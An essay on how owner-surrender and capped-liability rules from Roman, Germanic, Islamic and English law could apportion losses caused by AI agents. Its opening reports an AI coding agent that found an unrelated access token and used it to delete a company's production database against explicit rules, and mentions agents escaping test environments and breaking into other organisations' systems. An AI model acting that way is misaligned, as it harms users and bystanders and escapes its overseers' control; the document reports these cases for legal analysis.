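# Owner surrender and bounded liability as models for harms caused by autonomous agents

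## Who pays when something that cannot be sued does harm

Owner surrender and bounded liability are two old ways of dividing a loss between the owner of a being that acts on its own and the people it harms. Under owner surrender, the owner could hand over the slave or animal that did the damage and owe nothing more. Bounded liability caps what the owner owes at a fixed limit, such as the value of a fund. Roman, Jewish and medieval English law all used rules of this kind, and lawyers have returned to them since companies began using AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, writing code or sending messages, without a person approving each step.

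The Roman rules governed enslaved people, who were human beings and not tools. Lawyers who work on AI study those rules as ways to divide a loss, not as a model for how to treat anyone.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which engineers use for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's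 data. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups.

Nobody had asked for the deletion, and Crane had set written rules against destructive commands. Railway gives the same account in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab writes that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails, and he also contacted lawyers.

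The loss was much smaller than it first looked. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway kept separate disaster backups off site and that its staff restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The remaining harm was about 30 hours of disruption and a good deal of unpaid manual work at small businesses that had never chosen to use Cursor.

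Four companies were involved in the nine-second deletion. PocketOS put the agent to work and left the token where the agent could find it. Anysphere built the tool, Cursor, and Anthropic built the underlying model. Railway's interface carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation. PocketOS and Railway, the two companies that have commented, disagree about the token. Crane of PocketOS writes that he created it only to manage web domains, and that every Railway token carries full powers whatever its purpose. Abdelwahab of Railway says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest option gave users more access than the work required. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on all deletions. Several days after the event, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that its reporter had seen no statement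 from Cursor or Anthropic.

### Why someone else has to answer

A human contractor who deleted a client's database on a guess could expect a claim for damages, but no one can bring that claim against Cursor's agent. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which proposes law reform in England and Wales, explains that this is because AI systems have no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company owe duties and be a party in court. An agent also owns nothing, so no one could collect on a judgment against it. Some person or company has to be liable in its place, and the Law Commission worries that in some cases none will be, which it calls a "liability gap".

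Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, turn to Roman law. Roman masters expected their slaves to make business decisions, and when some of those decisions went wrong, the law had to split the resulting risk between the master and the people who had traded with the slave. Heine and Quintavalla do not propose copying Roman law, since they write that slaves were persons with the full mental capacities of any human being and could do far more than an AI system can.

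Some lawyers and officials doubt that the law has much of a gap to close. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in July 2026 that existing law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects to describing AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) reports his argument at a September event that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do.

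The PocketOS case only partly supports the sceptics. Human choices contributed to the deletion (the stray token, the missing confirmation step), and as Brinsa notes, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access people had given it. A court would have several possible defendants to consider. But Ferguson's description does not fit, because nobody told this tool to delete anything. The Law Commission is also right that a gap in liability is not necessarily a problem. The law already leaves victims to bear many losses caused by other people, and whether it should do the same for losses caused by agents depends on what liability is for.

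### Contract, delict and the grounds of liability

The two main sources of claims for money are contract and delict. A contract claim arises when someone agreed to pay or perform and did not. A delict, in Roman law, is a private wrong such as theft, injury or damage to property, and the victim needs no earlier agreement with the wrongdoer to claim. Its modern counterpart is roughly what English-speaking lawyers call a tort.

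The difference determines who can claim what from whom. PocketOS used Cursor under a contract, and contracts for AI tools tend to offer few remedies. As of September 2026, the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, limit the company's total liability to a customer to the greater of 100 dollars or the customer's fees for the previous six months. A customer who pays 50 dollars a month could recover at most 300 dollars. Anyone who lets the tool run code without review also assumes all the risks, including data loss. Business customers may have a separate agreement that replaces these terms. Such a cap is a common form of bounded liability, set by one party and accepted by the other.

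A driver who arrived at a rental counter that Saturday had no contract with Anysphere and so had not accepted its liability cap. *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*, a summary of the Taskforce's draft statement by the law firm Pinsent Masons, sets out the English rule that a purely economic loss gives rise to a claim only where a "special relationship" exists, which usually means a contract. The price of a replacement car is a purely economic loss, so the driver would probably have no claim against Anysphere.

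A claim usually rests on fault, which in practice means negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it heavily, it had never hurt anyone before, and no one can explain why it did this time. The makers could argue that the injury was unforeseeable, but this argument is weak because a machine that moves around a home could obviously hurt a child somehow. Their better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution. If they did, they breached no duty, and the negligence claim fails even though the robot is known to have injured the child.

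Strict liability removes that defence because it does not depend on fault. In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers of defective products that cause physical harm. How the Act applies to software is unclear, and the Law Commission is reviewing it.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer is liable for an employee's negligence at work even when the employer did nothing wrong, and according to Pinsent Masons that includes negligent use of AI. Vicarious liability does not extend to the AI system itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), on the Taskforce's final text, explains that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable in the first place, and an AI tool cannot be one. A firm is therefore automatically liable for a careless human buyer, but if it replaces the buyer with an agent that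 makes the same mistake, the injured party has to find some human carelessness behind it or another ground, such as a defective product.

American courts are still testing negligence, product liability and agency law on facts that none of these doctrines were developed to address, according to *AI and the Law Series overview*, a commentary by the New York law firm Wilk Auslander. The commentary uses PocketOS as its example.

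Limits on what a victim can recover affect voluntary creditors, who chose to deal with the agent, differently from involuntary creditors, whom it harmed without any dealing. A voluntary creditor can ask what would cover the agent's debts, raise the price, demand payment in advance or walk away, but an involuntary creditor can do none of these. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how AI agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, reached the internet in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic also got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems that summer. Those organisations had no part in the tests and no chance to bargain over the risk.

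### Three questions for every rule

Ancient, medieval and modern rules on this subject differ enormously in wording. Three questions make them comparable.

The party liable for the harm may be the owner, the holder (whoever had control at the time) or the maker. For an AI agent, the candidates are chiefly the deployer, which puts the agent to work, and the developer, which builds the model. The party that controls a system is often not the one that most influenced how it behaves. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital system that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The hospital can switch the tool off but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data never meets a patient but may have influenced the result more than anyone. In the PocketOS case, the deployer was also the first victim. If deployers were liable, Crane's company would have lost its data and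 then owed the rental firms compensation.

A liability rule may require fault, knowledge of the danger, or neither. Under a fault rule, a court would ask whether leaving the token in that file was careless. Under a knowledge rule, it would ask what each company already knew about agents of this kind. As evidence relevant to that question, Crane cites a Cursor team member's public acknowledgement, in December 2025, of a critical bug after an agent had deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop. If the rule required neither fault nor knowledge, the court would ask only whether the agent caused the loss.

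Liability may cover the full loss, be limited to the value of the agent or of a fund, or be zero. Under noxal surrender, a Roman owner could hand over the agent that did the harm instead of paying, which in effect limited liability to the agent's value. The peculium, a fund that the slave managed and the master owned, limited liability to the value of the fund.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have already used medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person can be held to account for them. Farrar describes the resulting classes as Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves. How much the owner of the pit bull should pay is a separate question, and it can be the one that matters most to a victim.

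### The purchasing agent

An invented case shows why the amount matters. A firm deploys a purchasing agent, built on another company's model, to buy stock. The firm could sell the agent for 5,000 euros. The agent controls a fund of 10,000 euros, which legally belongs to the firm. It orders goods from a supplier and leaves a bill of 30,000 euros unpaid. Separately, it causes 200,000 euros of damage to someone who has never dealt with the firm. The case leaves open whether anyone at the firm was careless or knew that the agent was dangerous, because several of the rules depend on that.

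The supplier is a voluntary creditor with a claim in contract, and the stranger is an involuntary creditor with a claim in delict. If one limit covered both claims together, the four possible amounts would be as follows.

| Limit on the firm's liability | Most the firm pays (euros) | Loss left with supplier and stranger (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 230,000 | 0 |
| Value of the fund | 10,000 | 220,000 |
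| Value of the agent | 5,000 | 225,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 230,000 |

The two middle rows are close to each other and very far from the first. They also do not show a second choice, which is who may claim on what. If the supplier and the stranger share the fund in proportion to their claims, each gets a little over four cents on the euro, about 1,300 for the supplier and 8,700 for the stranger. If only the supplier may claim on the fund, the supplier recovers a third of the bill. If the stranger's sole remedy is to receive the agent, the stranger gets an asset worth 2.5 per cent of the damage.

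The supplier could have foreseen this. A seller who knows that only 10,000 euros are available to pay for an order can refuse to deliver 30,000 euros' worth of goods on credit. The stranger had no such choice and has by far the larger claim.

Even under the rule in the first row, victims may not recover all they are owed. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. If the firm has only 50,000 euros in total, the supplier and the stranger can recover at most 50,000 between them, even under unlimited liability.

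## Handing over the wrongdoer in Roman law

A Roman slave was judgment-proof because everything the slave held legally belonged to the master. As a rule, a son or daughter under a father's power, which normally lasted until his death, owned nothing either. If a slave, son or daughter stole, damaged property or hurt someone, the victim had a claim against the head of the household. He had to pay for the harm or hand over the wrongdoer, whether or not he had helped to cause it. Daube (1939), in *Nocere and Noxa*, considered this by far the best system for wrongdoers who had nothing to pay with.

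Lawyers call this duty noxal liability, from *noxa*, a Latin word for harm, and the victim's claim a noxal action. The rule is at least as old as the Twelve Tables, the code that Rome adopted around 450 BC. Most of the detail survives in the Digest, a collection of extracts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533. Scott (1932) translated it into English as *The Digest or Pandects*. Title 4 of book 9 covers noxal actions, so 9.4.7 refers to the seventh extract in that title. Most of its extracts are by Ulpian and Paulus, who wrote in the early third century. Gaius gives a shorter account in his second-century textbook, *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*.

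### From the claim to the surrender

Suppose a slave smashes a merchant's jars of wine. The merchant takes the slave's owner before the praetor, the magistrate who decided which claims went to trial. The owner can decline to contest the claim, but Ulpian explains at 9.4.21 that he must then give up the slave. If he neither defends the slave nor delivers him, the praetor can let the merchant lead the slave away, and the merchant becomes the new owner.

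An owner who contests the claim joins issue with the merchant, meaning that they fix the terms of the dispute and send it to a judge. If the judge finds that the slave did the damage, the owner owes whatever a free wrongdoer would have owed. But Gaius writes at 9.4.1 that an owner who has lost the case can avoid paying by surrendering the body of the offender.

Brtko (2025) argues in *Noxae deditio delikventného otroka v prameňoch rímskeho práva* that most owners had to choose earlier, before joining issue, and that the extracts allowing a later surrender deal with special cases such as shared ownership. But Gaius mentions no such restriction at 9.4.1, where he defines noxal actions in general.

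Brtko concludes from several extracts that an owner who surrendered a slave transferred ownership to the victim, rather than merely giving the slave up. The victim could then use the slave's labour or take revenge on him. By Justinian's time, the slave's one remedy was to raise enough money to cover the victim's loss and ask the praetor for his freedom, which he could do even against his new master's will.

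### The smaller of two sums

Let D be the damages and V the slave's value. An owner who loses the case will pay the damages if D is less than V and surrender the slave if D is greater. His loss is therefore the smaller of the two, min(D, V). If D is greater than V, the victim receives D − V less than the damages owed.

If a slave worth 4,000 sesterces steals a cup worth 1,000, his owner owes 2,000, because the ordinary penalty for theft was double the value. The owner pays and keeps the slave. If the slave instead burns down a barn and the owner owes 10,000, the owner does better to surrender him and lose only 4,000. The barn's owner receives the slave and bears the other 6,000 himself.

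The calculation depends on the slave being worth the same to everyone, and often he was not. An owner who relied on a trained bookkeeper might pay well above the market price to keep him, while a victim with no use for a bookkeeper would have to find a buyer.

Payments did not count towards the cap either. Gaius notes at 9.4.20 that an owner who pays for one offence remains liable for the next, to the same plaintiff or to anyone else. If the slave worth 4,000 commits three thefts and each leads to damages of 3,000, an owner who pays every time loses 9,000. Surrendering the slave on the first claim would have cost 4,000 and ended the owner's exposure to the other two. An owner who suspected more claims were coming therefore had a reason to surrender the slave early.

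If the slave died before the parties joined issue, the owner owed nothing, as Julian states at 9.4.39. V had fallen to zero, and the victim bore the whole loss.

### Liability follows the wrongdoer

The defendant in a noxal action was whoever owned the slave at the time of the lawsuit, even if someone else had owned him when the harm occurred (Ulpian, 9.4.7). If a slave injures someone in March and his owner sells him in April, a victim who sues in May sues the buyer. Gaius also covers changes in the wrongdoer's status. If the owner frees the slave, the former slave becomes personally liable and the noxal action ends. If a free man commits a delict and later becomes someone's slave, the claim against him turns into a noxal action against his master.

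Heirs were also liable, but only because they now owned the slave. Ulpian adds at 9.4.42 that the claim lasted as long as someone had the power to surrender the slave, however much time had passed.

These rules made buying a slave risky, since the buyer could become liable for a claim that nobody had mentioned. The edict of the aediles, the magistrates who supervised the markets, therefore required sellers to announce publicly whether a slave was still subject to liability for damage, along with any disease or habit of running away (21.1.1 in Scott's translation). A buyer who knew of the claim could offer less.

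A victim who bought the slave who had wronged him could no longer sue, because no one could owe a debt to himself. Roman jurists disagreed about what happened if he then sold the slave. Gaius and his school held that the claim had ended permanently, while the rival school thought it revived as soon as the slave had a different owner.

The liability of people who held a slave without owning him was less certain. Someone who had borrowed a slave, or had taken him as security for a loan, was not the defendant in a noxal action. Paulus explains at 9.4.22 that the owner was still the right person to sue, provided he had the means to get the slave back. A possessor in good faith, who wrongly believed that the slave was his, was a harder case. Ulpian makes him liable for the slave's thefts at 9.4.11, but Brtko points to another extract in which Ulpian says that when a slave kills, the owner is liable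 rather than the good-faith possessor.

At 9.4.13 Gaius extends liability even to possessors in bad faith, reasoning that it would be absurd to make honest people defend a lawsuit and leave robbers safe. Some twentieth-century scholars whom Brtko cites suspected that Gaius had only asked whether such possessors were liable, and that later editors turned his question into a statement. Liability for holders who were not owners may therefore be a late addition to the system.

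### The owner who knew

An owner who had known of the wrong lost the cap on his liability. In Digest 9.4.2, Ulpian says that if a slave kills someone with his owner's knowledge, the owner owes the full damages, as though he had done the killing himself, but an owner who did not know owes no more than the surrender of the slave.

The exception for an owner who knew of his slave's act applied only if he could have prevented it and let it happen. Paulus gives the example at 9.4.4 of an owner who sees his slave do damage across a river but cannot stop him. In the legal sense, this owner does not know. Neither Ulpian nor Paulus extends the exception in these extracts to an owner who was not paying attention, so the cap still limited a careless owner's liability.

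An owner's knowledge of a wrong also counted against him only if he already owned the slave when it was committed. Paulus considers a man who watches a stranger's slave commit a wrong and then buys the slave. The victim can bring only a noxal action against him, because he did not own the slave at the time.

An owner who did know still owed the full sum under 9.4.5 after selling or freeing the slave, and even after the slave's death. The owner's death ended the claim, since his heir had done nothing wrong.

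A victim had to choose whether to plead that the owner knew of the wrong. In the case of the barn, proving this would raise the recovery from 4,000 to 10,000. But Paulus warns at 9.4.4 that a victim who sued on the owner's knowledge, and lost because the owner had not known, could not sue again to demand the slave, and so recovered nothing. Until the trial ended, he could switch to the noxal claim, and a victim who had begun with a noxal claim could likewise try to prove knowledge.

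### Being able to produce the slave

Surrender applied only if the slave was in the owner's power, which Ulpian defines at 9.4.21 as the owner having the opportunity and the ability to produce him. A slave who had run away or was out of the country did not qualify, and the victim had to wait until the slave came back. A pawned slave was in the owner's power only if the owner had the money to redeem him. Paulus says the owner did not have to sell property to raise it.

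An owner might be tempted to lie about having the slave. When an owner denied having him, the praetor let the victim either make the owner swear to it or go to trial on terms that removed the owner's option to surrender the slave. If the victim proved at trial that the owner had the slave, or had dishonestly got rid of him, the owner owed D in full. Otherwise, the victim lost the case.

The oath was the safer course for the victim because it did not rule out a later suit. Sabinus, an earlier jurist whom Ulpian cites, held that the victim could sue again if the slave later came into the owner's power, since the owner had sworn only that the slave was not in his power at the time.

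To defeat the claim, an owner might also sell the slave, free him or tell him to run away. Paulus treats these as fraud at 9.4.24. Where the owner had sold or freed the slave, the victim could pursue either the fraudulent owner or whoever was now liable for the slave's wrong, but not both. Paulus writes at 9.4.26 that the praetor meant to stop owners from thwarting victims, not to give victims a profit.

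Losing the option to surrender the slave was a weak penalty when the claim was small. In the case of the stolen cup, the owner would have paid 2,000 anyway, so he lost nothing more if he lied about the slave and the victim exposed him. In the case of the barn, the same lie raised the owner's loss from 4,000 to 10,000.

Outright abandonment is harder to reconcile with the rule against fraudulent release. Ulpian reports at 9.4.38 Julian's opinion that an owner who abandoned a thieving slave was free of the claim, because the slave at once ceased to belong to him. The victim then had no owner to sue. Unless Julian meant only owners who were not trying to avoid a claim, his opinion would let an owner evade the rule by abandoning the slave.

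### Several owners, several victims and slaves of slaves

Two brothers own equal shares in the slave who burned down the barn. Under Ulpian's rule at 9.4.8, the victim may sue either brother for the whole 10,000, and the one he sues must deliver the entire slave or pay in full. He cannot hand over only his half share, which would limit his loss to 2,000 and make the victim joint owner of the slave with the other brother. If the other brother refuses to give the slave up, the one who paid can claim a contribution from him afterwards. Until the parties join issue, however, either brother can avoid liability by giving up his share.

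One brother might also have known of the wrong when the other did not. Paulus (9.4.17) thinks it unjust that an owner who knew should go free because his innocent partner has surrendered a worthless slave. The victim keeps the slave and can sue the brother who knew for the damages less the slave's value. In the barn example, that is another 6,000.

When several people had claims over the same slave, the owner could not surrender him to each of them. Ulpian considers the possible solutions at 9.4.14 and prefers the first victim to obtain judgment over the first to bring a claim. Anyone who wins later cannot enforce the judgment against the original owner. The size of the loss played no part, so a claimant with a small loss could take the slave ahead of someone with a much larger one. Since liability followed the slave, the other claimant would presumably have had to sue the new owner.

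Groups of slaves raised the opposite problem, because an owner whose ten slaves robbed a house together might face ten penalties for one robbery. The praetor limited the victim to what he could have recovered from a single free thief. According to Paulus at 9.4.31, Sabinus and Cassius held that the value of any slaves the owner had surrendered counted towards that limit.

A slave's fund, the peculium, could include other slaves, called under-slaves. At 9.4.19, Paulus discusses a ship whose captain is a slave and has one of the sailors as his under-slave. If the sailor does damage, the victim sues the owner at the top, who can surrender the sailor out of the captain's peculium. If the captain ordered the act, or knew of it and allowed it, the claim concerns the captain himself. Suppose the sailor is worth 1,000, the captain is worth 6,000, and the damage comes to 10,000.

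| Who knew and could have stopped the sailor | What the owner may surrender | Owner's loss (sesterces) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The sailor | 1,000 |
| The captain | The captain | 6,000 |
| The owner | Nobody | 10,000 |

An owner who staffed his ship with cheap under-slaves kept his exposure low as long as nobody above them was involved.

### Vengeance bought off, or a limit on an innocent owner's loss

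The Roman jurists explained the option to surrender as fairness to the owner. Gaius writes that it would be unjust for a master to lose more than the slave's body because of the slave's misdeed, and Ulpian gives much the same reason at 9.4.2. On this view, the owner's liability would naturally be unlimited, and the law limits it because he is innocent. Much of the Digest fits this view, since the cap disappears when the owner knew of the misdeed or lied, and the jurists treat a surrendered slave as a sum of money to set against the damages.

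Oliver Wendell Holmes argues in *Early Forms of Liability*, the first lecture of *The Common Law* (Holmes, 1881), that the jurists had the history backwards. In his account, early law gave the victim a right to the offender's body so that he could take revenge. Payment began as a privilege that let the owner buy off the revenge, and surrender only much later came to be seen as a way to reduce a debt.

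Holmes's best evidence is Digest 9.4.2, where Ulpian reports the older jurist Celsus's view that under the Twelve Tables a theft by a slave gave rise only to a noxal action, even when the master knew of it (Holmes's notes quote the Latin). If the option to surrender the slave had begun as protection for innocent owners, there would have been no reason to extend it to owners who knew of the theft. The exception for owners who knew came in with the Aquilian law, a statute on damage to property that Holmes dates about two centuries after the Twelve Tables.

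Holmes also relies on the rule that the victim sued the slave's present owner. If liability had been based on the owner's fault, he argues, the victim would have sued whoever controlled the slave when the harm occurred. That is true, but only the present owner could hand the slave over, so the rule fits a system of capped compensation equally well.

In a damaged passage, Gaius appears to accept that an owner could satisfy a judgment by handing over the body of an offender who had died a natural death. A dead slave was worthless as compensation, so the rule makes better sense if the victim had a right to the body itself. Holmes found the same idea in the historian Livy's account of the Samnites, who were at war with Rome and sent the Romans the body of a man who had broken a truce and then killed himself.

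Another of Daube's examples from Livy is less secure. After a Roman army made a humiliating peace with the Samnites, Rome repudiated the treaty and offered up the commanders who had agreed to it, in words that echo noxal surrender. Daube thinks the Roman priests invented this formula for the occasion, in imitation of private law, and calls it a cheat. The formula suggests that Romans already knew noxal surrender in private disputes, but it is little help in explaining why the practice began.

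Holmes's Greek parallels show that the idea was not unique to Rome. In Plato's *Laws*, an owner must give up a slave who wounds someone or pay for the loss. Because Plato was designing an ideal code, Holmes also cites a speech by the Athenian orator Aeschines. It mentions, as an everyday fact, that the city banished stones and pieces of steel that had killed a man, which nobody could have expected to provide compensation.

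Buckland (1908), in *The Roman Law of Slavery*, accepts that the system began in private vengeance but distinguishes that origin from how it later worked. The payment started as an agreed settlement and later became the victim's right, with surrender as the alternative. Surrender gradually lost its purpose as revenge, until some jurists came to see the money as the main liability. The jurists who worked out the detailed rules show no sign of knowing how the system began, and their decisions do not depend on its origin.

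Buckland's account is the most convincing because it fits both bodies of evidence. Vengeance explains why owners had the option to surrender the slave, and the jurists' idea of fairness explains the exceptions they made to it. So nobody set the cap by asking how much loss an owner should bear. V was the slave's market price, which did not depend on how much damage the slave could do.

### Slaves, sons and daughters

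V was also the price of a human being. In *The Position of Roman Slaves*, Schermaier (2023) warns that most Roman legal texts discuss slaves only because they were part of someone's dispute, and reveal slaves' rights and duties only indirectly. The extracts on noxal surrender establish who gets the slave but contain little about what happened to him afterwards. Holmes writes that the victim could do as he pleased with the surrendered slave.

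The slave had almost no say. Pomponius states at 9.4.33 that a free person under someone else's power may always defend himself, whereas a slave depended on his owner to defend him. But if the slave claimed to be legally free, the court had to stop the case until it had settled his status.

Fathers could originally surrender their children in the same way. A father conveyed his son to the victim by mancipation, a formal ceremony of sale, and in Gaius's day the two schools of jurists were still arguing about whether he had to perform it once or three times. The practice had died out by the sixth century, and Justinian's law limited noxal surrender to slaves. His lawyers called the old rule inhuman. They wrote of the anguish of a father who had to give up his son, and thought it indecent to hand over a daughter. They kept the rule for slaves and defended it with the reason Gaius had given.

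## Surrender and forfeiture in medieval law: slaves, beasts, objects and ships

The Franks wrote down the Salic Law around the year 500, a generation before Justinian's lawyers defended noxal surrender. Under this code, handing over a slave who had killed a free person settled only half of what the owner owed. As later lawmakers adapted the idea, English kings claimed things that had killed people, and shipowners obtained a cap on their liability that remains in American law.

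### Half the price of a life

The early medieval codes fixed a wergild, a sum paid to a dead person's family to prevent a feud. *The Punishment of servi in Merovingian and Carolingian Legal Texts* (Leyendecker, 2025) gives the Salic figures as 200 solidi (gold coins) for a free Frank and 100 for a Roman. If a slave killed a free person, the owner gave up the slave as half of the wergild and paid the other half in money.

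Suppose a slave worth 30 solidi killed a free Frank, whose wergild was 200 solidi. A Roman owner would have surrendered the slave and lost 30 solidi. Under Frankish law, the owner surrendered the slave and also paid half the wergild, for a total loss of 130 solidi. His loss was V + W/2, where V is the slave's value and W is the wergild, so it was no longer capped at the slave's value. The victim's family received 130 solidi in value instead of 200, because the slave counted as 100 solidi regardless of his price.

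Under a Salic rule that Holmes cites in *The Common Law*, the owner of a domestic animal that killed someone likewise paid half the compensation and gave up the animal for the other half. Holmes also mentions a gloss on the slave rule that excused the master from paying if the dead man or his relatives had mistreated the master or the slave.

If one slave killed another, the two owners divided the killer between them, perhaps by sharing his labour. A free man who stole something worth two denarii owed 15 solidi, but a slave who did so received 120 lashes unless someone paid three solidi, or one denarius a lash. Leyendecker cautions that the code does not show how far anyone applied these rules.

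English kings issued similar rules in the late seventh century, but the amounts differed sharply between kingdoms. In Kent, according to the *Dooms of Hlothaere and Eadric* (685–86), a master gave up the killer and also paid the victim's full wergild. If the killer had escaped, the master paid the value of one more man and had to swear, with others supporting his oath, that he had been unable to catch the killer. Under Roman law, a victim had to wait for an escaped slave to return.

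Under law 74 of King Ine of Wessex, the owner of a Welsh slave who killed an Englishman could either surrender the slave to the victim's lord and relatives or pay 60 shillings to "purchase his life" (translation from the Medieval Sourcebook's *Slavery in Anglo-Saxon England*).

| Code and victim | Victim's wergild | What the owner gave |
|---|---|---|
| Salic Law, free Frank | 200 solidi | The slave and 100 solidi |
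| Kent, freeman | 100 shillings | The slave and 100 shillings |
| Kent, nobleman | 300 shillings | The slave and 300 shillings |
| Wessex, English commoner | 200 shillings | The slave or 60 shillings |

Ine's rule is the closest to the Roman one. Another law in the *Dooms of Ine* values a Welsh slave at 60 shillings, or sometimes 50. The ransom was therefore about the slave's price, and the owner lost roughly the same amount whether he surrendered the slave or paid. The family of an English commoner who was killed received about 140 shillings less than the full 200.

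Under Ine's law, an owner who refused to pay the ransom for a slave who had killed someone had to free the slave. If the slave had free relatives, they then owed the wergild, although a free man could disown a relative who was a slave. If no one paid, the dead man's family could do what they liked with the slave. The law limited the owner's loss and left the slave and his kin liable for the rest.

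Two centuries later, King Alfred required the owner of a beast that wounded someone to hand it over or settle with the victim, though for dog bites he set fines that rose with each offence. If a tree killed a man while he and others were felling it, his family received the tree and had 30 days to take it away. Surrender survived to some extent in 1333, when an English judge said that a man whose dog killed a neighbour's sheep owed nothing if he promptly offered the neighbour the dog.

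The English codes do not follow the order Holmes proposed for Germanic law, which he believed had developed, like Roman law, from surrender alone to personal liability for the owner. The oldest code, from Kent, imposed the heaviest liability on the owner, and Holmes concedes that Alfred seems to have returned to more primitive ideas. Kings could evidently choose between capping the owner's liability and requiring full payment, and neighbouring kingdoms chose differently within a few years of each other.

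### Surrender or redemption in Islamic law

Muslim jurists developed the owner's choice in more detail than the Germanic codes did. In the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, the master of a slave who accidentally killed or injured someone could either surrender ownership of the slave to the victim or the victim's heirs, or redeem the slave by paying full compensation for the injury. The twelfth-century jurist al-Marghinani sets out the rules in the *Hidaya*, a standard manual of the school.

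Al-Marghinani's reason for the choice differs from Gaius's. When a free man killed by accident, his support group, the *aqila*, shared the compensation so that a mistake would not ruin him. A slave's master took the place of that group, but he was only one person, so the option to surrender the slave protected him from ruin. In this explanation, the cap is a substitute for spreading the loss among many people.

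The Hanafi rule for several victims was fairer than the Roman one, which gave the slave to the first victim to obtain judgment. Compensation was 1,000 dinars for a free man's death and 500 for an eye. If a slave killed one man and put out another's eye, the master could surrender him to both claimants, who then owned him in shares of two thirds and one third. To keep the slave, the master had to pay both sums in full, 1,500 dinars. As in Rome, paying for one injury gave the master no credit against a later one.

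If the slave died before the master had chosen between surrender and payment, the claim ended, but a master who had already chosen to pay still owed the money. A master who freed the slave knowing of the injury owed the full compensation, because he had made surrender impossible and so had in effect chosen to pay. If he had not known, he owed the smaller of the compensation and the slave's value. This is the formula min(D, V) from Roman law, which the jurists here stated as a sum of money. They also applied it when a slave had borne the master's child or had been promised freedom on the master's death, since the master could not transfer such a slave.

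If a slave damaged property, however, the slave could be sold to pay for the damage unless the master paid instead, so the victim received money rather than a person. The Shafi'i school, another of the four, used sale for bodily injuries as well. With a sale, a victim who had no use for a slave did not have to find a buyer.

The Hanafis also allowed a slave to be sold to pay commercial debts. If a master authorised a slave to trade, the slave's trading debts attached to his person (in Arabic, his *raqaba* or neck). Creditors were entitled to payment from his business earnings first. If those fell short, a judge could sell the slave and divide the price among the creditors in proportion to their claims, unless the master paid them off.

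Suppose the slave is worth 400 dinars, his business holds 600, and he owes 1,500. The creditors can recover 1,000 but cannot claim the master's other property. The slave himself still owes the remaining 500, which they can claim if he ever becomes free. Under the Shafi'i rule, the creditors could take the 600 in the business but could not have the slave sold.

Al-Marghinani defends the larger Hanafi fund partly on commercial grounds, arguing that people are more willing to trade with a slave if his own value can be used to pay his debts. A master who freed an indebted trading slave therefore had to pay the creditors the slave's value. The creditors' added security put the slave at risk, because he could lose his home and come under a new master if his business failed.

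### The object that killed

In England, the Crown replaced the victim's family as the recipient, so the family that would have received the tree under Alfred's law got nothing. An object or animal that caused a death became a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". By the thirteenth century, the coroner, the royal official who investigated sudden deaths, had it valued at an inquest, and its owner forfeited it or paid that value. The king was supposed to spend the money for the good of the dead person's soul, but in practice it was royal revenue, and kings often granted local lords the right to collect it.

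The owner's innocence was no defence. Holmes quotes a book of about 1530 in which a man kills another with a third person's sword, and the Crown takes the sword. Forfeiture also applied after a sale, so if a horse struck a man and its owner sold it before the man died, the buyer lost the horse.

Scottish law was more selective. The Crown took a wild horse that carried its rider over a cliff, but not a tame horse that a foolish rider had spurred into deep water, because then the fault was the rider's. Nor did it take a mill whose wheel had crushed a man, because a lifeless thing could not commit a crime. English law did allow lifeless things to be forfeited, and how much the Crown could take depended on whether they had been moving. William Blackstone explains in his *Commentaries* (1765) that if a man fell while climbing the wheel of a stationary cart, only the wheel was forfeit. If the cart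 was moving when it ran him over, the Crown could take the cart and its load as well, since their weight had made the injury worse.

Until the nineteenth century, deodands were usually small. Indictments for homicide had to state the value of the weapon, and Holmes's example is a penknife worth sixpence. Then people began to die in railway accidents, and the machines involved were worth well over a thousand pounds. Coroners' juries, which set the value of deodands, used them to punish companies they thought careless. On 24 December 1841, a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, and nine passengers died. The jury called the deaths accidental but set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and carriages.

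None of that money was for the families, who had no claim of their own. English judges had held since 1808 that no one could sue for the loss caused by another person's death. A passenger who lost a leg could sue a negligent railway company, but the widow of a passenger who died could not.
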